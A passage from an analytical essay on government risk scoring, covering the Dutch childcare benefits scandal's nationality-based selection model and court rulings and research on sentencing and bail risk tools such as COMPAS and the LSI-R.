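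Any parent who faced an intensive check, however the tax authority had chosen them, could have to produce contracts, invoices, records of hours, payslips and bank statements. The owner of one childminding agency told the Tweede Kamer inquiry that a client's papers made a pile almost as thick as a telephone directory, and that the tax authority had supplied a small envelope to return them in. The tax authority sometimes lost documents, even ones sent by registered post. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

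People who had to repay benefits normally had 24 months. They could ask for a plan based on what they could afford, but the authority refused this to anyone it had labelled as acting with "intent or gross negligence". Between 2012 and 2019, 25,000 to 35,000 people who asked for such a plan received the label. For two weeks in February 2016, staff cleared a backlog by applying it to everyone whose childcare debt for a year exceeded €3,000, or whose other benefit debts came to €5,000 or more. About 920 people got no individual assessment. The government later reviewed 110 files and could not justify 94% of the labels by the standards of 2020, mostly for lack of documentation. From 2015 the collection centre also used a program with fixed thresholds to produce letters refusing to take part in debt restructuring, and staff no longer had to assess cases above the threshold. This program was much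 simpler than the risk model, but it may well have done more harm to families already in debt.

### Discrimination by nationality

The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. People do not have to be Dutch to receive childcare benefit, so the agency did not need to know whether they were. The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, told the Tweede Kamer inquiry that a risk model may treat people differently if there is an objective justification, but that there was none here. In 2021 the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million, partly for the model's use of nationality in childcare benefit between at least March 2016 and October 2018. The fine was also for keeping data on second nationalities and using nationality to search for organised fraud, so part of it was for what officials did without the model.

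Amnesty International called the model racial profiling. The government replied that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor, but this is hard to take seriously because lacking Dutch citizenship raised a person's score. Amnesty also inferred that whoever designed or used the model believed some nationalities were more prone to fraud. The weights alone cannot prove this, because they came from past cases, but the points for Nigerians and Dominicans in the 2010 proposal suggest that at least one official thought so. Amnesty's other main objection was secrecy. Neither officials nor parents could see the reasons for a score, so parents could not challenge their selection. Amnesty described the model as "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal.

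According to the Tweede Kamer report, the cabinet and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, both concluded that there was institutional racism at the tax authority. This finding about the organisation fits the evidence better than one about the model alone would.

Nobody can now tell how many people the model selected because of their nationality. The inquiry could not reconstruct how the model worked because it did not receive the input data, the model itself or the results of its monthly runs. The government accepted that the model had selected disproportionately many single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. It attributed this partly to low earners receiving larger benefits, but could not rule out bias. The high-benefit filter looked only at the amount claimed. Even so, by the inquiry's figures, 21% of the highest-risk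 group lacked Dutch nationality, against less than 5% of other applicants, and 82% had a household income below €20,000, against 7%. Taking nationality out of the model would have removed an unlawful ground for suspicion, but immigrants would probably still have faced more checks than other people.

### What the agency found in its own files

The agency's study, published in December 2024, reports that the model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 67,000 for housing benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Officials decided every case, and reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them. This rate doesn't establish how good the model was at finding errors, because the study has no random sample of applications for comparison, and officials could stop a benefit just because somebody had not answered a letter.

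The model selected applications from more than 80,000 people, and the government had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the scandal. These victims make up about 7% of the people selected and about an eighth of the 44,000 who have received compensation. Some other check may have caused even these victims' losses. But the 7% figure makes the model look less harmful than it was, because most of the selections concerned housing benefit and the scandal was about childcare. In the study's sample, 146 of 500 childcare cases selected by the model involved a recognised victim, compared with 23 of 500 housing cases.

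The study examined whether officials had been harsher with people selected by the model than with those selected in other ways. Agency staff went through 2,400 files, half from the model and half from other checks, and recorded each step officials had taken. For childcare benefit, the comparison group was parents caught by the high-benefit filter. Of these 500 parents, 145 were recognised victims, almost exactly the same number as in the model group.

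The Dienst Toeslagen study found no sign of harsher treatment of the model group. Officials had phoned someone about the case in 140 of the 1,200 model files and in 83 of the comparison files. They had entered 28 people from the model group and 34 from the comparison group in a register of suspected fraud, and passed only three files from each group to a fraud team. The biggest difference was that officials more often flagged people in the model group, so that any later application or change would also go to an official. They did this after 233 of 600 childcare checks, compared with 186 of 600 in the comparison group, but rarely asked the people they had flagged for new evidence.

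The study has several limitations. The agency was investigating itself, although it used staff who had not handled the model's cases, and two outside professors supervised the work. The agency did not assess whether the model had been right to select anyone or whether officials' decisions were correct. The comparison group for housing benefit was unsuitable because the agency had often recently checked those people and had little left to ask them. It had requested information in 12 of those 600 cases, compared with 423 of the 600 selected by the model. The agency also could not compare how often people received the "intent or gross negligence" label, which followed 3,085 of the model's 26,054 childcare selections.

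The researchers also deliberately took equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from each group, so they could not find out whether the model's selections ended in a stopped benefit more often than other checks did. They could compare how officials treated people during checks that ended the same way, and for childcare benefit the model does not seem to have made this treatment worse.

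By law, the agency had to send a reminder and wait for its deadline to pass before stopping a benefit over missing information. The sample includes 100 childcare cases in which the model selected the application and an official stopped the benefit. Officials had requested information in 92 of them, received no complete reply in 88, and sent a reminder in 6. In the comparison group, they received no complete reply in 53 cases and also sent 6 reminders. The two professors warned that officials may have been unnecessarily hard on everyone.

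The model influenced who went through a dangerous process, but had little to do with why the process was dangerous. If the agency had drawn applications at random, its officials would probably have checked about as many families and still ruined some, though fewer of those would have been immigrants or single mothers. With fair checks, the model would still have discriminated, but most of the people it picked would have lost only some time finding their receipts. Software that only selects cases can therefore contribute to serious harm when the checks that follow are harsh.

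### Three branches of government and 44,000 payments

Parliament investigated the scandal twice. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), published in December 2020, established what had happened to the parents, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The second inquiry examined how it could have happened. The official English summary of *Blind voor mens en recht* (House of Representatives, 2024) concludes that all three branches of government had been "blind to their inhumane and unjust treatment of citizens". It found that Parliament had passed poor laws, failed to repair them and pressed for tougher action on fraud; that the executive had acted unlawfully; and that the administrative courts had failed to protect people despite knowing about the devastating results.

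Risk models come under only one of the inquiry's six main conclusions, that the government violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment when it used their data to fight fraud. Most of the others concern problems that a better model would not have fixed. For example, the government expected anti-fraud work to pay for itself out of the money it recovered, which gave agencies a reason to look for fraud where there was none. The inquiry warned that the same thing could happen again. It recommended abolishing the system of benefits paid in advance, and moving the court that had upheld the all-or-nothing rule out of the Council of State, which also advises the government on legislation.

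The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. It expected a few thousand victims but has paid 44,000 people, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The article summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose seven sources said that at least 20,000 of these people were not victims. They had qualified because the agency had supposedly stopped their benefit without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Officials warned from the beginning that many of them had received such letters. The agency had records of the correspondence, and government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate, but the responsible ministers had not let the compensation staff use them. The sources said politicians and senior officials feared being accused of treating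 parents unfairly again.

If this is right, some of the 5,500 recognised victims in the agency's study were not victims either, and the model's share of the harm is even less certain. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It said it had chosen to believe parents because it assumed the records were incomplete, and that it could not tell how many people it had wrongly paid without reassessing every file.

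## On what grounds have courts allowed risk scores at sentencing?

Courts in the United States have allowed risk scores at sentencing mainly because a judge still makes the decision. The judge may consider the score but must have other reasons for the sentence. A defendant also gets a hearing, an explanation of the sentence and a chance to appeal. These protections did little to help most of the people affected by the Australian and Dutch schemes.

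COMPAS, the best-known of these scores, gives the judge a chart of how an offender ranks against other offenders. It does not calculate a sentence, although people often describe it as software that sentences offenders.

### How COMPAS turns answers into a score

The American company Northpointe, now Equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998, according to a factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019). Corrections departments use it to decide how closely to supervise offenders and what help to offer them, such as drug treatment. An official fills in a questionnaire using the offender's criminal file and an interview. The questions cover past arrests and failures on parole, as well as friends, drug use, work, money, housing and boredom.

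Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) separates risk scales, which predict reoffending, from needs scales, which describe problems that supervision might address. The risk scores depend largely on criminal history, and less on factors such as criminal associates and drug use. The company treats the exact weights as a trade secret.

The software combines the relevant answers into a raw score, then ranks it within a comparison group of other offenders. Someone in the lowest tenth of the group gets a 1 and someone in the highest tenth gets a 10. Scores from 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

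An 8 therefore means that about 70% of the comparison group looked less risky, not that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending. Roughly 30% of the group will always be rated "high", even if few of them would ever reoffend. The steps between scores are also uneven. In the guide's general comparison group of 7,381 offenders, raw scores for general reoffending ran from about −2.8 to 1.9. A gain of 0.3 raw points could move a person from a 6 (medium risk) to an 8 (high risk), while two people 1.5 points apart could both get a 1.

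Each agency chooses its comparison group, so the same man might get a higher score when compared with people on probation than when compared with prisoners. The judge usually sees the scores in a presentence report, which a corrections officer writes about the offender's background after a conviction. The report may also list answers from the questionnaire, but it does not show how the software weighted them.

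### Eric Loomis's three arguments

The leading ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges: trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement let the judge take them into account.

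Loomis scored as high risk on all three COMPAS scales, which covered misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. The presentence report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor still told the judge that the scores were factors in choosing the appropriate sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision, and the risk assessment, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

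Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. The judge refused, saying the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. All seven justices of the state's highest court upheld the refusal.

Loomis first argued that the score's secret weights violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. He said his case was much like one from 1977, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a death sentence because the judge had relied partly on a report that the defence had not seen. The Wisconsin court disagreed, because Loomis had received the same report as the judge. It included 21 questions with his answers, such as that he had been arrested twelve times, and he could have corrected any mistakes or offered other evidence that the score was wrong.

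He also argued that the judge had sentenced him based on what other people had done. The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. A young, unemployed person who was first arrested early and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence without ever committing a violent offence. The court said this would be a problem if the score decided the sentence, but that alongside other evidence it gave the judge more complete information. It expected judges to disregard a score that did not fit the person in front of them. Wisconsin's corrections department already expected its staff to disagree with the software's score in about 10% of cases.

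Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how. Loomis thought the software treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. The court ruled against him without settling who was right. It reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both. It also said Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

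Northpointe's guide supports the state's account, since the default comparison group contains only people of the offender's own sex. But that makes the court's point about accuracy hard to accept. If men tend to have higher raw scores, comparing offenders only with their own sex lowers men's ranks, which probably helped Loomis, and raises women's. An 8 would then mean a lower chance of reoffending for a woman than for a man, and a judge who didn't know this could treat them as equally dangerous.

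The justices would have struggled to notice any of this. Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also turned down Northpointe's offer to submit a brief, which Abrahamson thought was a mistake because "the court needed all the help it could get".

### Considering a score without relying on it

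The Wisconsin Supreme Court attached conditions to its approval. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The court pointed out that sentences also serve to punish and deter, and that a forecast of reoffending is irrelevant to how much punishment an offender deserves. Judges may use the score to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, to set conditions such as drug testing, and to help assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The score cannot be the deciding factor in that assessment.

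These conditions are hard to reconcile. If a judge finds that somebody cannot safely live in the community, the usual result is prison, so a score that informs that finding also helps to decide whether the person is imprisoned. Loomis's judge had mentioned the risk assessment in the same sentence in which he ruled out probation. The court excused this because he had other reasons and had given the score little or no weight.

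Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. This doesn't seem to solve the problem. There is little point in showing a judge a score that never changes a sentence, and the court clearly wanted scores to change some decisions, because otherwise they could not keep any low-risk offenders out of prison. But if scores sometimes change sentences, then in some close cases a score will be the reason that a person goes to prison.

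The evidence that the score had not affected Loomis's sentence came from the sentencing judge, after Loomis had challenged the sentence. The judge may well have been right, since he believed that Loomis had been involved in a shooting. But people do not always know what influenced them, and an appeal court cannot check independently.

### Secret weights and general warnings

Loomis could check the information used to calculate his score, but not the calculation itself. If the report listed twelve arrests and the true number was eight, he could produce his record. But he could not recalculate the score with eight arrests, so he could not tell the judge whether the mistake mattered. He also could not find out whether the software had added up his answers correctly or gave a very old arrest more weight than a judge would think fair.

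Publishing the weights would have fixed these problems, but it would not have shown how well COMPAS predicts reoffending. Testing that requires comparing people's scores with whether they later reoffended, which researchers can do without seeing the formula. New York and California had carried out such studies, but Wisconsin had not completed one, so Loomis had neither the formula nor local results with which to challenge his score. He also could not insist that the score pass the test for scientific evidence at trial, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

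The court's best argument was that the alternative is often worse. It noted that judges and corrections officers had long made such decisions by intuition or standard practice, and nobody can inspect how a judge privately weighs each factor. This is a fair point and may justify using a well-tested score, but it is a weaker defense of a secret one. A judge who acts on a hunch still has to give reasons that the defendant can dispute and a higher court can review, whereas neither can examine how secret software arrived at a score of 8.

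For future cases, the court required presentence reports with a COMPAS score to list the limits on its use and to give judges five warnings:

- The company has kept the weights secret.
- The score identifies high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- It compares defendants with a national sample, Wisconsin has not yet tested it on its own population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
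- It was developed for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The warning about minorities drew partly on *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica whose analysis Northpointe disputed.

These warnings are hard for a judge to use because they omit how large the errors might be and, in most cases, in which direction they run. A judge cannot tell from them whether to treat a Black defendant's score of 8 as a 7, a 5 or an 8. Explicitly adjusting for race would also raise a legal problem, since Wisconsin defendants have a right not to receive a sentence based on race. A more useful warning would include how many people in Wisconsin with a score of 8 had reoffended within, say, two years, with separate figures for different groups. The state had no such figures when the court ruled.

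Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record whenever they considered a score. This record would at least show a higher court whether the judge had understood the score. The majority did not require this discussion, and upheld Loomis's sentence even though his judge had never seen most of the new warnings.

### Indiana and Kansas

The Indiana Supreme Court had approved a different tool six years earlier, with fewer reservations, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik, a young man with a long criminal record, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property. His presentence report included his score on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire about matters such as criminal history, work, family and attitudes. He scored 41, which put him in the high-risk category. The trial judge mentioned this twice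 and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

The court ruled that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and cannot determine the length of a sentence. One reason was that probation officers have to make subjective judgments when they fill in the LSI-R, such as how much a person needs to improve in some part of life, and the judge might see the person differently. According to its manual, the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". The rule also applies to low scores. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarises a companion case in which a defendant complained that his judge had not treated a fairly low score as a mitigating circumstance.

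But the Indiana court also encouraged judges to use scores when they design a probation programme or decide whether to suspend all or part of a sentence. This raises the same difficulty as in Wisconsin, because a score that affects the suspension also affects the time spent in prison. A person with two years of a six-year sentence suspended expects to spend less time there than one who has to serve all six.

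Malenchik's lawyer had also complained that the defence did not receive the scoring sheets before the hearing. The court thought it was enough that the defendant could see the result in the presentence report and argue against it. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* reports that an appeal court in Kansas later took the opposite view on disclosure in a case involving the same questionnaire, the LSI-R. The defendant, Walls, had received a strict form of probation generally meant for moderate- or higher-risk offenders, and could not get the details of his assessment. The Kansas court found that without them he could not challenge the accuracy of the information. It set aside his sentence and ordered a new one.

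The Kansas decision seems right, because a defendant who sees only the total score can't check how it was reached. Loomis was in a better position than Walls at first because he had seen his answers. But Walls won access to both his answers and the points assigned to each, and Loomis never got to see the points.

### A Canadian duty to test the tools

Canadian prisoners have had more success challenging whether tools have been tested on people like them. In the Supreme Court of Canada case *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The case concerned his treatment in prison, not his sentence, but the tools' results had influenced his security level,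 requests for temporary absences and recommendations about parole.

The prison service had known since 2000 of concerns that the tools might not work for Indigenous prisoners, but had done no research on the question. The Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v Canada* recounts that when Ewert complained, the service said it would seek an independent opinion but never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint and promised to review its tools. Two courts relied on this promised review when they dismissed an earlier case of his, but the service never completed the research.

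A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this duty covered only record-keeping, and that it made no sense to call a statistical score accurate or inaccurate. Seven of the nine judges rejected both arguments. They reasoned that because the government defended the tools as objective and scientific, it had even more reason to check them.

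Ewert did not have to prove that the scores were wrong. His own expert thought the tools were probably biased to some degree but could not say whether the effect was trivial or serious. The court asked whether the service had taken reasonable steps, and found that it had breached the statute by ignoring credible concerns for so long. To keep using the tools on Indigenous prisoners, the service would at least have to research how well the tools worked for that group.

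This rightly puts the burden on the prison service, because a prisoner cannot run a study of thousands of other prisoners and the service has their files. In Wisconsin, the lack of a local study led only to a warning, and the state could keep using the score. Ewert won because Parliament had written a duty of accuracy into an ordinary statute. The Canadian judges were no more generous than Wisconsin's about constitutional rights, and they rejected his claims under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms because he had not shown that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners.

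American legislatures could do the same, but many of their laws have instead promoted the use of scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court surveyed these laws in 2016 and reported that Kentucky required judges to consider risk assessment results, Pennsylvania had ordered the adoption of a tool to help determine sentences, and Washington told its courts to consider risk reports where available. Ohio required its corrections department to choose a "validated" tool, one that researchers have tested against later outcomes. Some of these laws may have changed since, and it is uncertain how many judges now see a score.

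Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for its own officers in 2012, and the courts then let judges use it. Michigan's corrections department also used risk assessments in its own work before it began supplying COMPAS results for sentencing. An opinion from the Michigan Supreme Court (2021) says this extension "seems consequential".

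## Can a risk score be accurate and fair enough to justify its use?

A good risk score can predict some things better than judges can, but COMPAS, the score in the *Loomis* case, wrongly predicts reoffending about a third of the time. It may still be worth using if judges would make worse mistakes without it and if its mistakes do not fall unfairly on one group. The Wisconsin court had little evidence on either point, but researchers have since produced much more, mostly about whether to release defendants before trial.

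### Bail decisions in New York

The most favourable evidence for risk scores comes from American bail hearings, where judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. That decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, whether or not the judge uses software. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past New York City cases and simulated a policy of jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk.

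In one study's main simulation, failures to appear in court, the only risk that New York law asked judges to consider, fell by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in failures to appear. Every category of crime also fell, including violent crime, and the simulated policy could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

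These numbers are hard to verify because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose two men have the same age, charge and criminal record. The judge releases one because his sister came to court and offered him a room, and jails the other. If researchers assume that the jailed man would have behaved like the released one, they probably underestimate the jailed man's risk, and the judge seems to have jailed a safe person for no reason.

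Kleinberg and colleagues could deal with this because New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, let the model choose ten to jail, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The judges released everyone in both groups, so the outcomes are known.

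The model still did better than the judges after such checks. But the headline figures depend partly on estimates, because the simulated policy would have released some people whom the judges had jailed. Statisticians are still working on this, which is called the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses a new set of methods for it, which their developers tried out in a criminal justice setting.

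Judges may also have goals that the model leaves out. A judge who releases a risky defendant with three small children may have predicted the risk correctly but decided that the children mattered more. The economist Ashesh Rambachan tried to separate bad predictions from different priorities, and estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News. So there is probably room for improvement, but a simulation can't show how much a city would achieve with judges still making the decisions.

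### Error rates in Broward County

The best-known evidence against risk scores also concerns defendants awaiting trial. ProPublica, whose investigation the Wisconsin court mentioned in its warnings, obtained COMPAS scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The main analysis covered 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

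| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share scored above 4, among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share scored 4 or below, among people with a new arrest (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share with a new arrest, among people scored above 4 | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a score above 4 as white defendants who did not. Black defendants were also 45% more likely to get such a score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records and the same later behaviour.

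Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everybody. According to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), the company showed that Black and white people rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate. Other critics of ProPublica found that this was also roughly true at each individual score. A 6, for example, meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups.

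ProPublica made a mistake in its data, but the mistake does not settle the argument. The county had scored some people too recently for a full two-year follow-up, and ProPublica kept those who already had a new arrest but dropped those who did not. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. A score above 4 was therefore correct less often than the table suggests, but the false positive and miss rates barely changed.

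The dispute was about race, but COMPAS did worse on Northpointe's own test when comparing men with women. Among people with scores from 8 to 10, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two complaints about race are mathematically linked. Any three of these quantities determine the fourth: the base rate, the false positive rate, the miss rate, and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.

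The formula follows from counting people. The number of reoffenders whom the score catches is the number of reoffenders multiplied by (1 − miss rate). For each of these correct labels, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. For example, if 60% of high-risk labels are correct, there are 40 wrong labels for every 60 correct ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the number of people who do not reoffend gives:

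false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − miss rate)

A risk score could have a PPV of 60% and a miss rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people will reoffend. The score labels 300 of them high risk. They make up 60% of the people with that label, so the other 200 people labelled high risk will not reoffend. Those 200 are among the 500 people in the group who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%.

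In the second group the base rate is 30%. The score correctly labels 180 of the 300 reoffenders high-risk and wrongly labels 120 other people. Because 700 people in this group will not reoffend, the false positive rate is only about 17%. Someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the high-risk label in the first group, although the score is equally reliable for both groups in Northpointe's sense.

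The state could equalise the false positive rates, while keeping the miss rates equal, in two ways. It could wrongly label 280 people in the second group as high risk instead of 120. But then only 39% of that group's high-risk labels would be correct, and a judge would have to remember that "high risk" means something different depending on the defendant's race. Or it could predict much better in the first group, so that 78% of that group's high-risk labels are correct, but developers would presumably have done this already if they knew how.

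The conflict shrinks as predictions improve, because if every high-risk label were correct, there would be no false positives in any group. The fairness problem in Broward County was so large partly because COMPAS was not very accurate. Secret weights and the use of race as an input do not cause the conflict, and it would remain if a judge rated people by instinct.

Each measure can mislead on its own. The false positive rate can fall without anyone being treated better. If the police start arresting many more harmless people from the first group, and the score correctly labels 500 of them low risk, the group's false positive rate drops from 40% to 20%, even though the same 200 people are still wrongly labeled high risk. An equal PPV does not show how many harmless people from each group are jailed.

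The consequences of a label matter more than the choice of statistic. Chouldechova considered a policy in which people labelled high risk get the longest sentence allowed and everyone else gets the shortest. The difference in average sentence between two groups is then the difference between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference in how often the groups get the label. If the two sentences differ by a year, then at Broward County's false positive rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. If the label led to help finding a job instead, the same error rates would give those Black defendants more help.

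Someone also has to decide how many harmless people may be labelled high-risk to catch one more reoffender. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. A county that adopts the company's cut-offs in effect accepts a particular ratio, probably without discussing it. This is a political choice, and a legislature is better placed to make it than a software company.

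### Untrained people and a two-variable formula

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, questioned whether COMPAS was accurate enough to be worth using. They recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real Broward County defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and number of past offences. The participants guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

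Dressel and Farid also built a formula with two inputs, age and total number of previous convictions, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* The formula did almost exactly as well as COMPAS, which they described as using 137 pieces of information. The company equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 describe an offender's needs and do not enter the risk score, and that the study lacked an independent sample to test its results. The first objection is fair, but it does not make COMPAS any more accurate.

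*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) argues that the experiment made prediction too easy for people. The descriptions of defendants contained little besides the most useful facts, and participants learned after every guess whether they had been right. Judges get long reports full of irrelevant detail and often never find out whether the defendant reoffended. About 48% of the defendants in the experiment had reoffended, so participants also did not have to predict rare events, whose likelihood people tend to overestimate.

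Lin and colleagues therefore ran new experiments with 645 participants and four sets of cases. When they stayed close to the original design, they got nearly the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. In the other three sets, people did worse than the software. The largest gap was for violent crime, where only 11% of defendants had a new arrest. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, participants who received feedback 83%, and participants without feedback 60%.

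Anyone could match the 89% by predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime, as Lin and colleagues point out. They learned more by testing how well people and software ranked defendants by risk. In one set of cases, from a state that used the LSI-R (the questionnaire in the Indiana case), 9% of the people had gone back to prison. When participants were given fuller descriptions, the half they ranked as riskier contained 58% of those who went back, compared with about 50% for a half chosen at random. The half the LSI-R ranked as riskier contained 74%. In another state's LSI-R cases, the figures were 57% for participants and 62% for the LSI-R.

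The participants were members of the public, so these results don't directly measure how well judges predict. But they suggest that scores have an advantage in the conditions under which judges work. They also don't undermine Dressel and Farid's point about simplicity, because Lin and colleagues fitted standard statistical models to the same facts that participants saw, and these did at least as well as the commercial tools. In the 9% cases, the half that these models rated as riskier contained 80% of the people who returned to prison.

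A state that wants a risk score could therefore probably write a short formula, publish it, and let defendants check their own scores, which Loomis could not do. This would remove the best excuse for keeping the weights secret. Publishing the formula would also expose some awkward choices. For example, Dressel and Farid's formula gives younger people higher scores, while judges often treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence.

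A score that predicts better than people do can still be a poor basis for locking someone up, especially when the aim is to prevent violence. Suppose a score labels 60% of future violent offenders high risk, along with 30% of other people, which is about how well the general COMPAS score separated people in Broward County. If 110 out of 1,000 defendants will be arrested for a violent crime, the label goes to 66 of them and to 267 of the others, so only about one label in five is correct.

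ProPublica found the same figure, 20%, for the separate COMPAS score for violence. At that rate, a court that detained everyone with the label would wrongly detain about four people for each one it rightly detained. Better software would help, but a high success rate is very difficult to reach because violence is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) treats this as a structural limit on risk assessment.

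### Arrests and offences

All of these accuracy figures come from comparing scores with official records, usually of arrests. The public wants to know who will commit a crime, and an arrest is only a rough sign of that. Many offenders are never caught, and the police sometimes arrest innocent people.

This matters more because the police catch a larger share of offenders in some places than in others. If 40% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, and the police catch half of them in the first, which they patrol heavily, but a quarter in the second, the arrest rates are 20% and 10%. A score that predicted arrests perfectly on average would rate defendants from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

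This problem affects both sides of the ProPublica dispute, because both relied on arrests. Northpointe's evidence shows that a given score meant a similar chance of arrest for Black and white defendants, but the same score may have meant different chances of offending. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives had probably committed crimes without being arrested. The gap between base rates of 51% and 39%, which makes the fairness conflict unavoidable, could also come partly from where police look for crime, though nobody can work out how much from arrest records alone.

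*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, accepts that risk tools have predictive power. But it finds that studies of their accuracy still usually rely on new arrests or convictions, and that field studies rarely discuss how biased samples might distort the results. It recommends putting more trust in studies of outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as failing to appear in court. This counts in favour of the New York simulation, since courts record who appears.

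Another response is to count only convictions. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database*, published in 2025, trained its models this way so that they would not learn from wrongful arrests. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out crimes that go undetected or do not end in a conviction. Counting only convictions also cannot fully correct for uneven policing, because people have to be caught before a court can convict them.

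Scores can also go wrong when a county borrows a tool built somewhere else. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool based on 1.5 million cases from 300 places in the United States. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The tool therefore marks far too many people there as dangerous, and judges detain too many. A local study would reveal this, so it is hard to excuse Wisconsin's decision to use COMPAS before finishing one.

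### The case against predicting individuals

Wang and colleagues think these problems are so persistent that governments should normally not base such decisions on predictions. They criticize what they call predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers COMPAS but not benefit formulas or police software that predicts which streets will have crime.

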